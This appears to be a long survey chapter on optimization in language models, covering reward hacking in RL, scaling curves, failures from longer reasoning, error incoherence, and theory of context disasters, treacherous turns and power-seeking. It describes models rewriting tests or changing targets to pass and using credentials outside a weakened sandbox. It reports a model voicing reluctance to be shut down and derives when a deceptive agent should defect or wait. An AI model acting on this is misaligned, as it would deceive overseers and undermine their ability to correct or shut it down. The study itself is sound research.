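Newer studies follow individual language models through training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as two program files. One file lists numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7, and a target, such as 22, and the model must fill in an expression that reaches the target, such as 3 × 5 + 7. The other file tests the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. The proxy reward depends on passing the test, and the true reward on solving the original puzzle.

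Of eight models trained directly by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then added a common warm-up step, in which each model first imitates solutions from a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating.

After the warm-up, the models still almost never cheated, but most of the previously honest ones began cheating within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles in the final tests. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain the exceptions, but they did not test this.

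A follow-up experiment used a warm-up set of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. For Llama3.2-3B, the share of cheats affected only how soon cheating took over, and all three versions reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the rate itself, which was about 19 percent with 5 percent cheats and around half with 10 or 20 percent. Under the same reward, the differences created by the warm-up nearly disappeared in Llama but persisted in Qwen, at least over the length of these runs.

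The starting point also determined which cheat a model used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without a warm-up, always changed the target to match an expression it could compute. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. Both cheats earn full reward, as does solving the puzzle, so several policies maximize the proxy. Cheating spreads because a model that still gets some puzzles wrong earns full reward more reliably by cheating than by solving them. A model that already solved every puzzle would earn no extra reward by cheating.

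### Predicting when hacking takes over

Under best-of-n, a tester who knows how often the base policy produces a strategy can calculate how often a larger budget will select it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* that this calculation doesn't carry over to training. They collected 325 training runs in which two small language models solved programming problems. In most runs the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and a model could pass by writing its own, easier version. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

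Models that hacked more at the start did not reliably reach onset sooner. For the same starting model, the timing of onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Onset tended to come earlier with more answers per problem, which is consistent with the waiting-time calculation above. It also tended to come earlier when easy problems came first. The researchers suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks.

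Chance also affects onset. The median onset in five runs of a recipe differed from the median in five more runs of the same recipe by an average of 23.5 percent. A simulator that the researchers fitted to ten runs of the smaller model predicted the larger model's median onset more accurately, with an average error of 11.3 percent. It tracks how likely each problem is to produce a correct answer, a hack or something else, and how reinforcing an answer to one problem affects the others. It can also simulate each recipe 100 times, which averages out much of the random variation.

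The researchers used the simulator to choose four problem orders that delayed onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that onset is predictable within a familiar setting. But the simulator is trained on runs in which someone has already labeled the hacks, so it can't be used to predict the exploitation of a loophole that nobody has noticed.

The researchers also chose 50 percent as the threshold for onset, and neither side of it corresponds to ideal pursuit of the reward. A model that writes its own tests on half of its attempts is still learning to do so on the other half.

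Once reward hacking begins, further training can reduce the true reward to zero. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within some 50 steps and leveled off, so the run would have looked converged to anyone watching only the proxy. The true reward, measured with the loophole removed, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training problems and to zero after two.

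To prevent the collapse, they trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which its weights moved, and afterward allowed only updates in those directions. The true reward then stayed above 0.5 for both passes. This is a preliminary result from one model, and the method requires clean examples, but it shows that the collapse was not inevitable with more training on that reward.

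### Smooth curves and shifting strategies

Engineers would like to predict a long training run from a short one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the share of problems solved, R, to the amount of computation, C, with the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, reaching 90 percent of the gain takes 9 times as much computation as reaching half, and reaching 99 percent takes 11 times as much as reaching 90 percent.

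One training run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, which is good evidence of convergence in value for that recipe. However, the ceiling depends on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same goal and training problems. A score that levels off may therefore still be far from the ideal score.

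A recipe that leads early can also fall behind later. Suppose two recipes start at 0.2, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and reaches half its gain after 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 and takes 3,000 hours to reach half its gain. The first leads 0.40 to 0.36 after 2,000 hours, but the second leads 0.55 to 0.49 after 20,000.

Estimating the ceiling requires a run long enough for its curve to bend toward it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its runs were too short to estimate A, so it fits only the local slope. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the saturating curve and a straight line in the logarithm of computation to two runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they extended training to nearly twice the computation, one run stayed closer to the straight line and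 the other leveled off. The runs differed only in whether the training problems included programming as well as mathematics. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such law holds for arbitrary environments.

Even an accurate curve can hide a change of strategy. Suppose an honest method passes a test 70 percent of the time and a hack always passes. As the model goes from using the hack in none of its attempts to using it in all of them, its score rises smoothly from 70 to 100 percent, as it might if the honest method were improving.

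In one real run that Cheng and colleagues fitted, the scores closely followed smooth curves while the model changed how it solved problems, though the run involved no hacking. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after, using a language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the original model used three methods, while the trained model used binary search all 16 times.

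They also show mathematically that a shift between strategies can produce scores that closely follow either kind of curve over a limited range. In their simplified model, the policy's skill at each strategy stays fixed after an early phase, and the score then rises only because the policy picks good strategies more often. So a good fit to a smooth curve is not evidence that the strategy has stayed the same.

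### New strategies or old ones

Researchers still disagree about where the strategies come from. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) summarizes recent analyses as finding that reinforcement learning often sharpens solutions that the base model could already reach. Some surprising support comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, in which Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers at random, so that the reward couldn't teach a model which ones were right. One saved version of OLMo-2 still improved from 13.5 percent to 80 percent on arithmetic problems in the best of 16 runs.

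The average gain in those runs was only 4.5 percentage points, and picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. But a few hundred random updates could hardly have taught the model arithmetic from nothing, so it probably had the ability already. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random text. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, one version of the model rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in its best run. It never passed 23 percent without that instruction.

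A model can have abilities that its score doesn't show. Mao and colleagues gave two versions of OLMo-2 the same training with correct rewards. Both versions scored 3.5 percent before training, but in their best runs one reached 8.5 percent and the other 55 percent.

Some evidence also suggests that training produces new strategies. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one problem, all 16 original answers compared pairs of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. However, 16 answers are too few to establish that a method is new. If the original model used a method 5 percent of the time, there would be a 44 percent chance that none of its 16 answers used it.

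The trained model did better than the original with a single attempt per question, but with 1,024 attempts it often solved fewer of the questions in a benchmark. This happens if training reinforces a method that works on most questions and suppresses one that a few questions need. Suppose the original model solves 90 percent of the questions in half of its attempts and the other 10 percent in 1 percent of its attempts. If training raises the success rate on the first group to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero, the single-attempt score rises from 45 to 81 percent, but the share of questions solved at least once in 1,024 attempts falls from nearly 100 percent to 90 percent.

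On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised the single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and coverage with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Even this gain in coverage doesn't require a new strategy. If a question's success rate rises from 1 in 5,000 to 3 in 5,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from 19 to 46 percent.

A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so whether a strategy is new may matter less than whether training can reach strategies that no feasible number of draws from the base policy would produce. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that a policy can improve only on attempts it has already sampled, but the policy producing those samples changes during training. Suppose a strategy has two steps, and the base policy gets each right once in 1,000 attempts, so the whole strategy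 appears once in a million. If the first step earns some reward by itself, training can make it routine, and the whole strategy then appears about once in 1,000 attempts. If only the complete strategy earns a reward, the policy must first sample the same one-in-a-million success that best-of-n needs.

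## Longer reasoning and larger language models

A user can give a trained language model a larger budget by letting it write more reasoning tokens before it answers, and a developer can train a larger model. If either change makes a model a better optimizer, its answers should improve, and repeated runs on the same question should agree more often because more of them reach the best answer. Longer reasoning raises accuracy on many standard tests but lowers it on some tasks, and the evidence on agreement between runs is mixed.

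### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. They tested nine models in two setups. In the controlled setup, they varied how much reasoning they asked for, using either keywords from "don't think" to "ultrathink" with a token budget or, for OpenAI's models, the low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, they let the model decide how long to reason, drew five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

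In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains one to five irrelevant items, either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. In the second task, the model predicts a student's grade from facts such as hours of study and sleep. The third uses 200 logic puzzles, in which the model works out from clues who has which property. The table gives the controlled results for three of the models.

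| Task | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No severe fall |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Rose | No significant change |
| Predicting grades without examples | Got worse | Little or no decline | Got worse |
| Logic puzzles | Rose, fell, then recovered | No clear trend, except a rise on the largest puzzles | Fell |

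The models failed in different ways. On the counting task, the simple answer often appeared partway through their reasoning, which then returned to the irrelevant details. A chess program can similarly drop a good move when it searches deeper.

OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one example, the prompt mentions a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often tried to solve the birthday problem instead. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when extra distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognize.

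In the grades data, hours of study have a correlation of 0.73 with the true grade. As Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing it the grades of 8 or 16 other students largely corrected this shift, so longer reasoning did less harm when the model had these examples.

On the logic puzzles in the natural setup, the models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, while in their longest they often tried every arrangement and doubted earlier deductions. The longer reasoning may not have caused this apparent change in kind. A model that makes an early mistake may write more because it is stuck. That could also explain why all three models in the table did worse with longer reasoning in the natural setup, while only R1 clearly did worse in the controlled one.

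The controlled setup has its own weakness, because a word like "ultrathink" also hints that the question is hard. The strongest evidence is therefore Opus 4's decline on the counting task with irrelevant mathematics, which appeared in both setups. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on several standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not how often it does.

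### A stated preference that shifted

Gema and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about how they would behave, including whether they would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60 percent of the time with little reasoning and 47 percent with the most. o3's rate rose from 72 to 76 percent, and R1's stayed at about 71 or 72 percent.

Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop, though it also questioned whether the reluctance was real or simulated. Testing it only without reasoning would have been misleading about how it answered with the larger budget.

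However, the researchers chose this set of questions because its trends were unusually clear. Most of the 15 sets they tried gave flat or noisy results, and some clear trends would turn up by chance among so many comparisons. The questions also measure what a model writes about being turned off, which may differ from what it would do.

A figure of 47 percent could mean that Sonnet 4 consistently accepts being turned off in about half of the questions, or that its answer to the same question changes from run to run. Only the first would suggest a settled preference. Telling them apart requires sampling many answers to each question.

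### Splitting error into bias and variance

Several of the same researchers made this distinction the subject of a second study. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a model's error into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from their average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

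incoherence = total variance / total error,

with both totals taken over a set of questions. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose answers are scattered evenly around the correct one scores 1.

The main results measure error by KL divergence, but a version using squared distances gave similar trends and is easier to calculate. For a question with four options, an answer is a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. A wrong answer differs from the correct one by 1 in two places, so its error is 2. The next table applies this to four imaginary models.

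| Behavior | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of questions, always gives the same wrong answer on each of the rest | 60% | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Right on 60% of attempts at each question, otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right on 60% of attempts at each question, otherwise picks a wrong answer at random | 60% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |
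| Right on 99% of attempts at each question, otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 99% | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

The first three models are equally accurate but have very different incoherence, so the measure reflects a difference that accuracy does not. The main objection to the measure is based on the last row. If a model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its error is 2(1 − p) and its bias² is 2(1 − p)², so its incoherence is p. A model that is almost always right can therefore have an incoherence close to 1, while one that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0.

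Critics raised this objection soon after the study appeared. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", and the later version of the paper uses the clearer term "error-incoherence". The measure describes the errors that remain, regardless of how many there are. Defenders can argue that the measure is still useful because failures that differ from run to run are less likely to add up to pursuing one wrong goal.

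That seems right for many separate runs, but we can infer little from it about a single long one. A model could pick a different wrong goal in each run, pursue it steadily to the end and still score as incoherent. The measure also counts deliberate randomness as variance, although random play is the best strategy in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

### Longer answers and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this as an extreme case, but it illustrates how a score near 50 percent can come from a model with no settled answer.

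Across the tasks, models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To control for this, the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate on average but much more incoherent, and the same was true of programming attempts with more actions.

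Comparing answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A plausible argument for an unusual option may take longer to write, in which case longer answers would be more varied even if longer reasoning had no effect.

The most useful experiment for predicting the effect of a larger budget changed the budget directly, by raising the models' reasoning settings on the science questions. Accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So the link the paper emphasizes between longer reasoning and more incoherence is mostly about which questions and attempts turn out long, and it doesn't show that giving a model more time makes its errors less consistent.

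Using the budget to average several answers had a clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table above, averaging 32 answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.015 and the incoherence from 60 to about 4 percent. Averaging is hard when an agent acts in the world, because it often can't undo one attempt before making the next.

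### Larger models

The study of model size used versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest version reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, but Llama 3 showed no rise in incoherence on the hardest general knowledge questions.

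Incoherence can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. For example, if a model's bias² and variance are both 0.2, and a model ten times larger has a bias² of 0.06 and a variance of 0.10, incoherence rises from 50 to 62.5 percent even though variance halves. In a blog post on the study, Hägele and colleagues reasonably describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error incoherence as "inconsistent".

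The idea that more intelligent agents might be less coherent came from Sohl-Dickstein (2023). The later study also reports his small survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered more intelligent. This is weak evidence about optimization, because an entity that pursues many goals well can still look less coherent than one with a single goal.

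### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a simple optimizer that takes downhill steps of a fixed length toward the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They then trained small language models, with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters, to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The training data contained 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each.

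In the test, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps, following its own predictions. Bias measured how far the average endpoint was from the lowest point, and variance measured how widely the endpoints were scattered. Both fell as models grew, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

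There is reason to be cautious about this conclusion, because the scatter comes from differences between starting points, whereas the variance in the other experiments came from repeated attempts at one question. The models always output their most probable prediction, so two runs from the same starting point would have been identical.

A perfect copy of the optimizer would probably also score as highly incoherent. Its steps never get shorter, so it would keep stepping over the lowest point and end slightly to one side of it. Because the starting points surround the lowest point, the endpoints would too, and their average would be close to it. Nearly all of the small remaining error would then count as variance. Incoherence may therefore have risen partly because the larger models had become better copies of the optimizer.

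Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a seriously flawed reward. If training used a flawed one, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. Khalifa and colleagues found models that fit this expectation, which cheated on more than 96 percent of number puzzles. Nearly all of these models' errors were of one kind when measured against the true reward, and they made hardly any when measured against the proxy.

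### Later tests of consistency

Later work used other measures of consistency, which makes it hard to say whether the results replicate. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without reasoning. Larger models and models that reasoned gave more consistent answers when the researchers reworded a question, though many answers still changed. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a model's answers can vary less overall while variance makes up a larger share of its error.

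The results for preferences are less regular. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models had more consistent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether preferences in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family move steadily in one direction as a quantity in the question changes. Those of the smallest version, Nano, did so in 58.2 percent of cases with reasoning on, compared with 41.3 percent for the much larger standard version with reasoning off. With reasoning on for both, the mid-sized Mini reached 74.3 percent and the standard version 58.6 percent.

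Reasoning therefore improved consistency on this measure, while model size had no steady effect. But reasoning weakened the overall ordering of preferences on a second statistical test, so whether it helps depends on the definition of consistency.

### Where longer reasoning helps

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rose with the computation used per question and then leveled off. Accuracy leveled off below about 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations on easy mathematics, and at much higher counts on competition problems and advanced science. This pattern looks like convergence in value. However, each point on the curve is a different model, so a single model with a growing budget might level off somewhere else.

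*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues against treating all test-time computation as one budget. A model can write one longer chain of reasoning, produce several complete answers, or search among unfinished ones, and these methods fail in different ways. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning does not by itself improve answers. Extra computation works best when it produces varied lines of reasoning and the system can judge them reliably.

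This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models gained from a second program when they could check it against examples. In the counting task, Opus 4 had nothing to check its answer against, and the extra reasoning gave it more chances to abandon a correct one.

### Comparing one release with the next

Comparing each new model with the one before may mislead as a way to study larger budgets. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic's models worked in a sandbox (a closed environment) that the testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

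Mythos 5.2 is also substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. Someone might conclude that models break out less often as they get more capable.

The figures can't support that conclusion, because a developer can change the training data, rewards and safeguards between releases as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the larger budget alone would have raised the rate from 39 to 50 percent, and better training then divided it by 16, to 3.1 percent. The rate would also be 3.1 percent if the budget had no effect and better training divided it by about 12.6. If the developer increased only the budget next time, the rate would be expected to rise in the first case and stay the same in the second.

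Changing the rewards changes the goal, so a comparison between releases may not hold the goal fixed. Safeguards can also make two products differ even when their training is the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has stronger protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

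Traits also do not all improve together. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more likely to assert claims it knew to be false when instructed to.

Comparing different sizes within one model family is fairer, although a developer may train the small versions differently from the large ones. The cleanest test of longer reasoning is the controlled setup of Gema and colleagues, in which the same trained model answers the same questions at every budget.

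## New options and strategic good behavior

Even an experiment that tests the same model on the same questions covers only the budgets that the testers try. With a larger budget, an agent may find an option it could not reach in any test, and that option may rank highest under its goal. *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that an AI system could therefore behave well while it is weak and badly once it is strong.

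### A wider set of options

Suppose programmers want people to be happy, so they build an agent whose goal is to make people smile. In the next table, U is the number of smiles an option produces, and V is how good the result is for people, where 0 is the value of never running the agent.

| Option | Smiles (U) | Value to people (V) | Search steps needed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its assigned tasks well | 10 | 10 | 1 |
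| Write comedy that people love | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Give people heroin | 1,000 | −500 | 10,000 |

An agent that always picks the option with the highest U among those it can find moves from its tasks to comedy and then to heroin as its search budget grows. Its goal and decision rule stay the same. Between 1 and 9,999 search steps, a larger budget never does harm and eventually quadruples V, so tests in that range would suggest that more search is good for people.

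In general, let P₁ be the set of policies an agent can find with a small budget, and P₂ a larger set that includes all of P₁. A context disaster occurs when

V(the policy in P₁ with the highest U) > 0 > V(the policy in P₂ with the highest U).

When the set of policies grows, U can't fall, because the old policies are still available. V can fall, even if U counts smiles perfectly and has none of the random errors that drive statistical overoptimization. The agent's behavior may also converge. If heroin produces more smiles than any other possible option, the agent will never switch again after choosing it.

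A larger budget can also change behavior without adding any actions, by letting the agent consider more possibilities. Suppose its search finds a far-fetched theory, with a probability of one in a trillion, under which some strange action would produce 10<sup>15</sup> smiles. The expected gain is 1,000 smiles, more than the agent expects from writing comedy. Arbital describes a similar failure in an agent whose utility has no upper limit. If the agent counted no more than 10,000 smiles, the theory would add almost nothing to the action's expected value.

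The example shows that a context disaster is possible, but more search would be harmless if the best options under U were also the best under V. The main disagreement is over how often the options that score highest on U are bad for people.

### Why the best option may be an extreme one

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the highest-scoring option will usually seem bizarre to people. It cites Stuart Russell's observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 kilograms of material and its score counts smiling faces of any kind. It can make a million faces that weigh a gram each, or a trillion that weigh a millionth of a gram each. It scores highest by making the smallest faces that still count, which are nothing like the happy people its designer had in mind.

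Simple patches may only change which extreme plan the agent chooses. In another of Arbital's examples, someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because more water scores higher. If a new rule forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. A score of 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less no longer rewards extra water, but an agent that is 99.9 percent sure of success can still become 99.99 percent sure by building machines that keep refilling the cauldron. An agent that accepts any plan with more than a 99.9 percent chance of success doesn't need those machines, but it has no reason to avoid them.

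These are thought experiments, and a well-chosen penalty can block some of the extremes. The extra machines raise the expected score by only 0.0009, so a penalty of 0.001 would stop the agent from building them. But the designer would need a suitable penalty for every harmful side effect, including ones that only a more capable agent could discover.

Strong optimization can also magnify small differences between goals. In *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), the mathematician Scott Garrabrant compares two agents that draw random numbers between 0 and 1. One keeps the number furthest from 0.499, and the other keeps the number furthest from 0.501.

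| Numbers drawn | Furthest from 0.499 is a high number | Furthest from 0.501 is a high number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With 10 draws the two agents are almost impossible to tell apart, but with 10,000 they choose opposite ends. If the designer wanted a number far from 0.501 and the agent used 0.499 instead, it would end up near 1, which is 0.499 from the designer's point. The best possible distance is 0.501, so the designer loses only 0.4 percent. A small error in the goal can therefore reverse an agent's behavior without doing much damage. The heroin example is a disaster because U and V assign very different values to one option.

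### When good behavior is a strategy

Suppose the agent that makes people smile learns about heroin before it can supply any, and understands that the programmers would change its goal if it tried to. It can produce more smiles in the long run by behaving well until nobody can stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the later change in behavior a "treacherous turn". Arbital distinguishes it from the first kind of context disaster by what the programmers and the agent each expect to happen to people.

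| | Programmers' early forecast | Agent's early forecast | Agent's later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New options appear | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

Expected utility determines when such an agent switches. Suppose it gets C from cooperating, G from defecting successfully and L from defecting and failing. If its chance of success is p, defecting is worth pG + (1 − p)L. For G greater than L, this is more than C when

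p > (C − L) / (G − L).

With C = 10, G = 100 and L = 0, the switch comes at 10 percent. At 9 percent, defecting is worth 9, so the agent cooperates, and at 11 percent it is worth 11, so the agent defects. The agent's behavior changes abruptly, even though its capability may have grown slowly and smoothly. Its expected utility barely changes at that point, staying at 10 until the threshold and then rising by 1 for each percentage point.

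The threshold depends on the payoffs as well as on capability. If the payoff from failure is L = −100, the agent needs a 55 percent chance of success to defect. If L = 0 but cooperating is worth 50, it needs 50 percent. If a successful defection would damage other things the agent values, so that G = 5 while C = 10 and L = 0, the formula gives 200 percent, and no increase in capability would make the agent defect.

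The formula assumes the agent has to choose now. Suppose its chance of success is 11 percent this year and it expects 50 percent next year. Cooperating this year and defecting next year is worth 10 + 50 = 60, compared with 11 for defecting now. The agent should wait if it has more than a 2 percent chance of still running next year with the same goal. So an agent can be well past the one-time threshold and still cooperate. An agent that expects its developers to replace it soon has more reason to act early.

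The flip is sharp only if the agent always picks the better option. Suppose it instead tilts a base policy that cooperates half the time. With β = 1, it defects 0.7 percent of the time when its chance of success is 5 percent, and 99.3 percent of the time when that chance is 15 percent. With β = 0.1, it defects 38 percent and 62 percent of the time, respectively. Testers therefore get earlier warning from an imperfect optimizer if they watch enough of its choices.

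Defection is a clear qualitative change in behavior, but an agent that crosses the threshold hasn't moved from limited to ideal pursuit of its goal. An agent that cooperates when defection has a 9 percent chance of success is already making its best available choice.

### Counting the goals that favor survival

The defection formula doesn't explain why defecting would be worth more to an agent than cooperating. One explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, money and other forms of power help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes.

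*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. If survival led to 1,000 outcomes instead of two, death would get the highest reward in only one of every 1,001 assignments.

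The general theorems compare two actions, A and B. If everything the agent could do after A has a counterpart after B, then B is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states. Because an agent in a shut-down state can't reach any other state, Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most of these assignments, an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future avoids shutdown if it has other places to settle.

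They also define the power of a state s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, V\*(s) is the highest discounted reward obtainable from s, R(s) is the reward in s itself, and E is an average over reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to any one of n states and stay there has a power of n/(n + 1).

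The theorems require an agent that acts optimally in a finite environment it fully observes. They also require the options after one action to closely match those after the other, which irregular randomness can prevent. The shutdown result is about where an agent ends up rather than how it gets there. Turner and colleagues give an example where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions.

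These results vary the goal and assume ideal behavior, so they don't show at what budget an agent with a fixed goal would begin to resist shutdown. That depends partly on the agent's planning horizon, since an agent that cares only about the next step gains nothing from options that come later.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to agents that don't act optimally, provided the agents' decision procedure is retargetable. Roughly, this means that for every setting that makes the procedure choose death, some rearrangement of that setting makes it choose survival. A procedure that always goes left isn't retargetable. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, which would link power-seeking to the optimization budget.

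But a procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also meets the condition, because it survives two thirds of the time whatever the rewards are. If it instead picked left or right at random, it would survive only half the time. The condition therefore covers behavior that most people wouldn't describe as seeking anything.

### What the theorems leave open

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems prove too little to support the arguments for catastrophe that rely on them. He points out that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it, and that an agent can pursue some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments for catastrophe require agents that seek that much power, while the theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

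The definition of power gives this objection some support. With random rewards between 0 and 1, going from one option to ten raises an agent's power from 0.50 to 0.91. Going from ten to a thousand adds only another 0.09, so a modest penalty for acquiring options would make the agent stop acquiring them early. But if a few outcomes were worth vastly more than the rest, extra options would stay valuable for much longer.

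Another objection, from *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), is that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who don't assign rewards at random. In the version of Pac-Man with 1,001 outcomes, picking out the one that ends the game takes about 10 bits of information, which a designer could supply by rewarding that outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards encouraging harmful power-seeking may be hard to avoid, though their theorems don't measure how hard.

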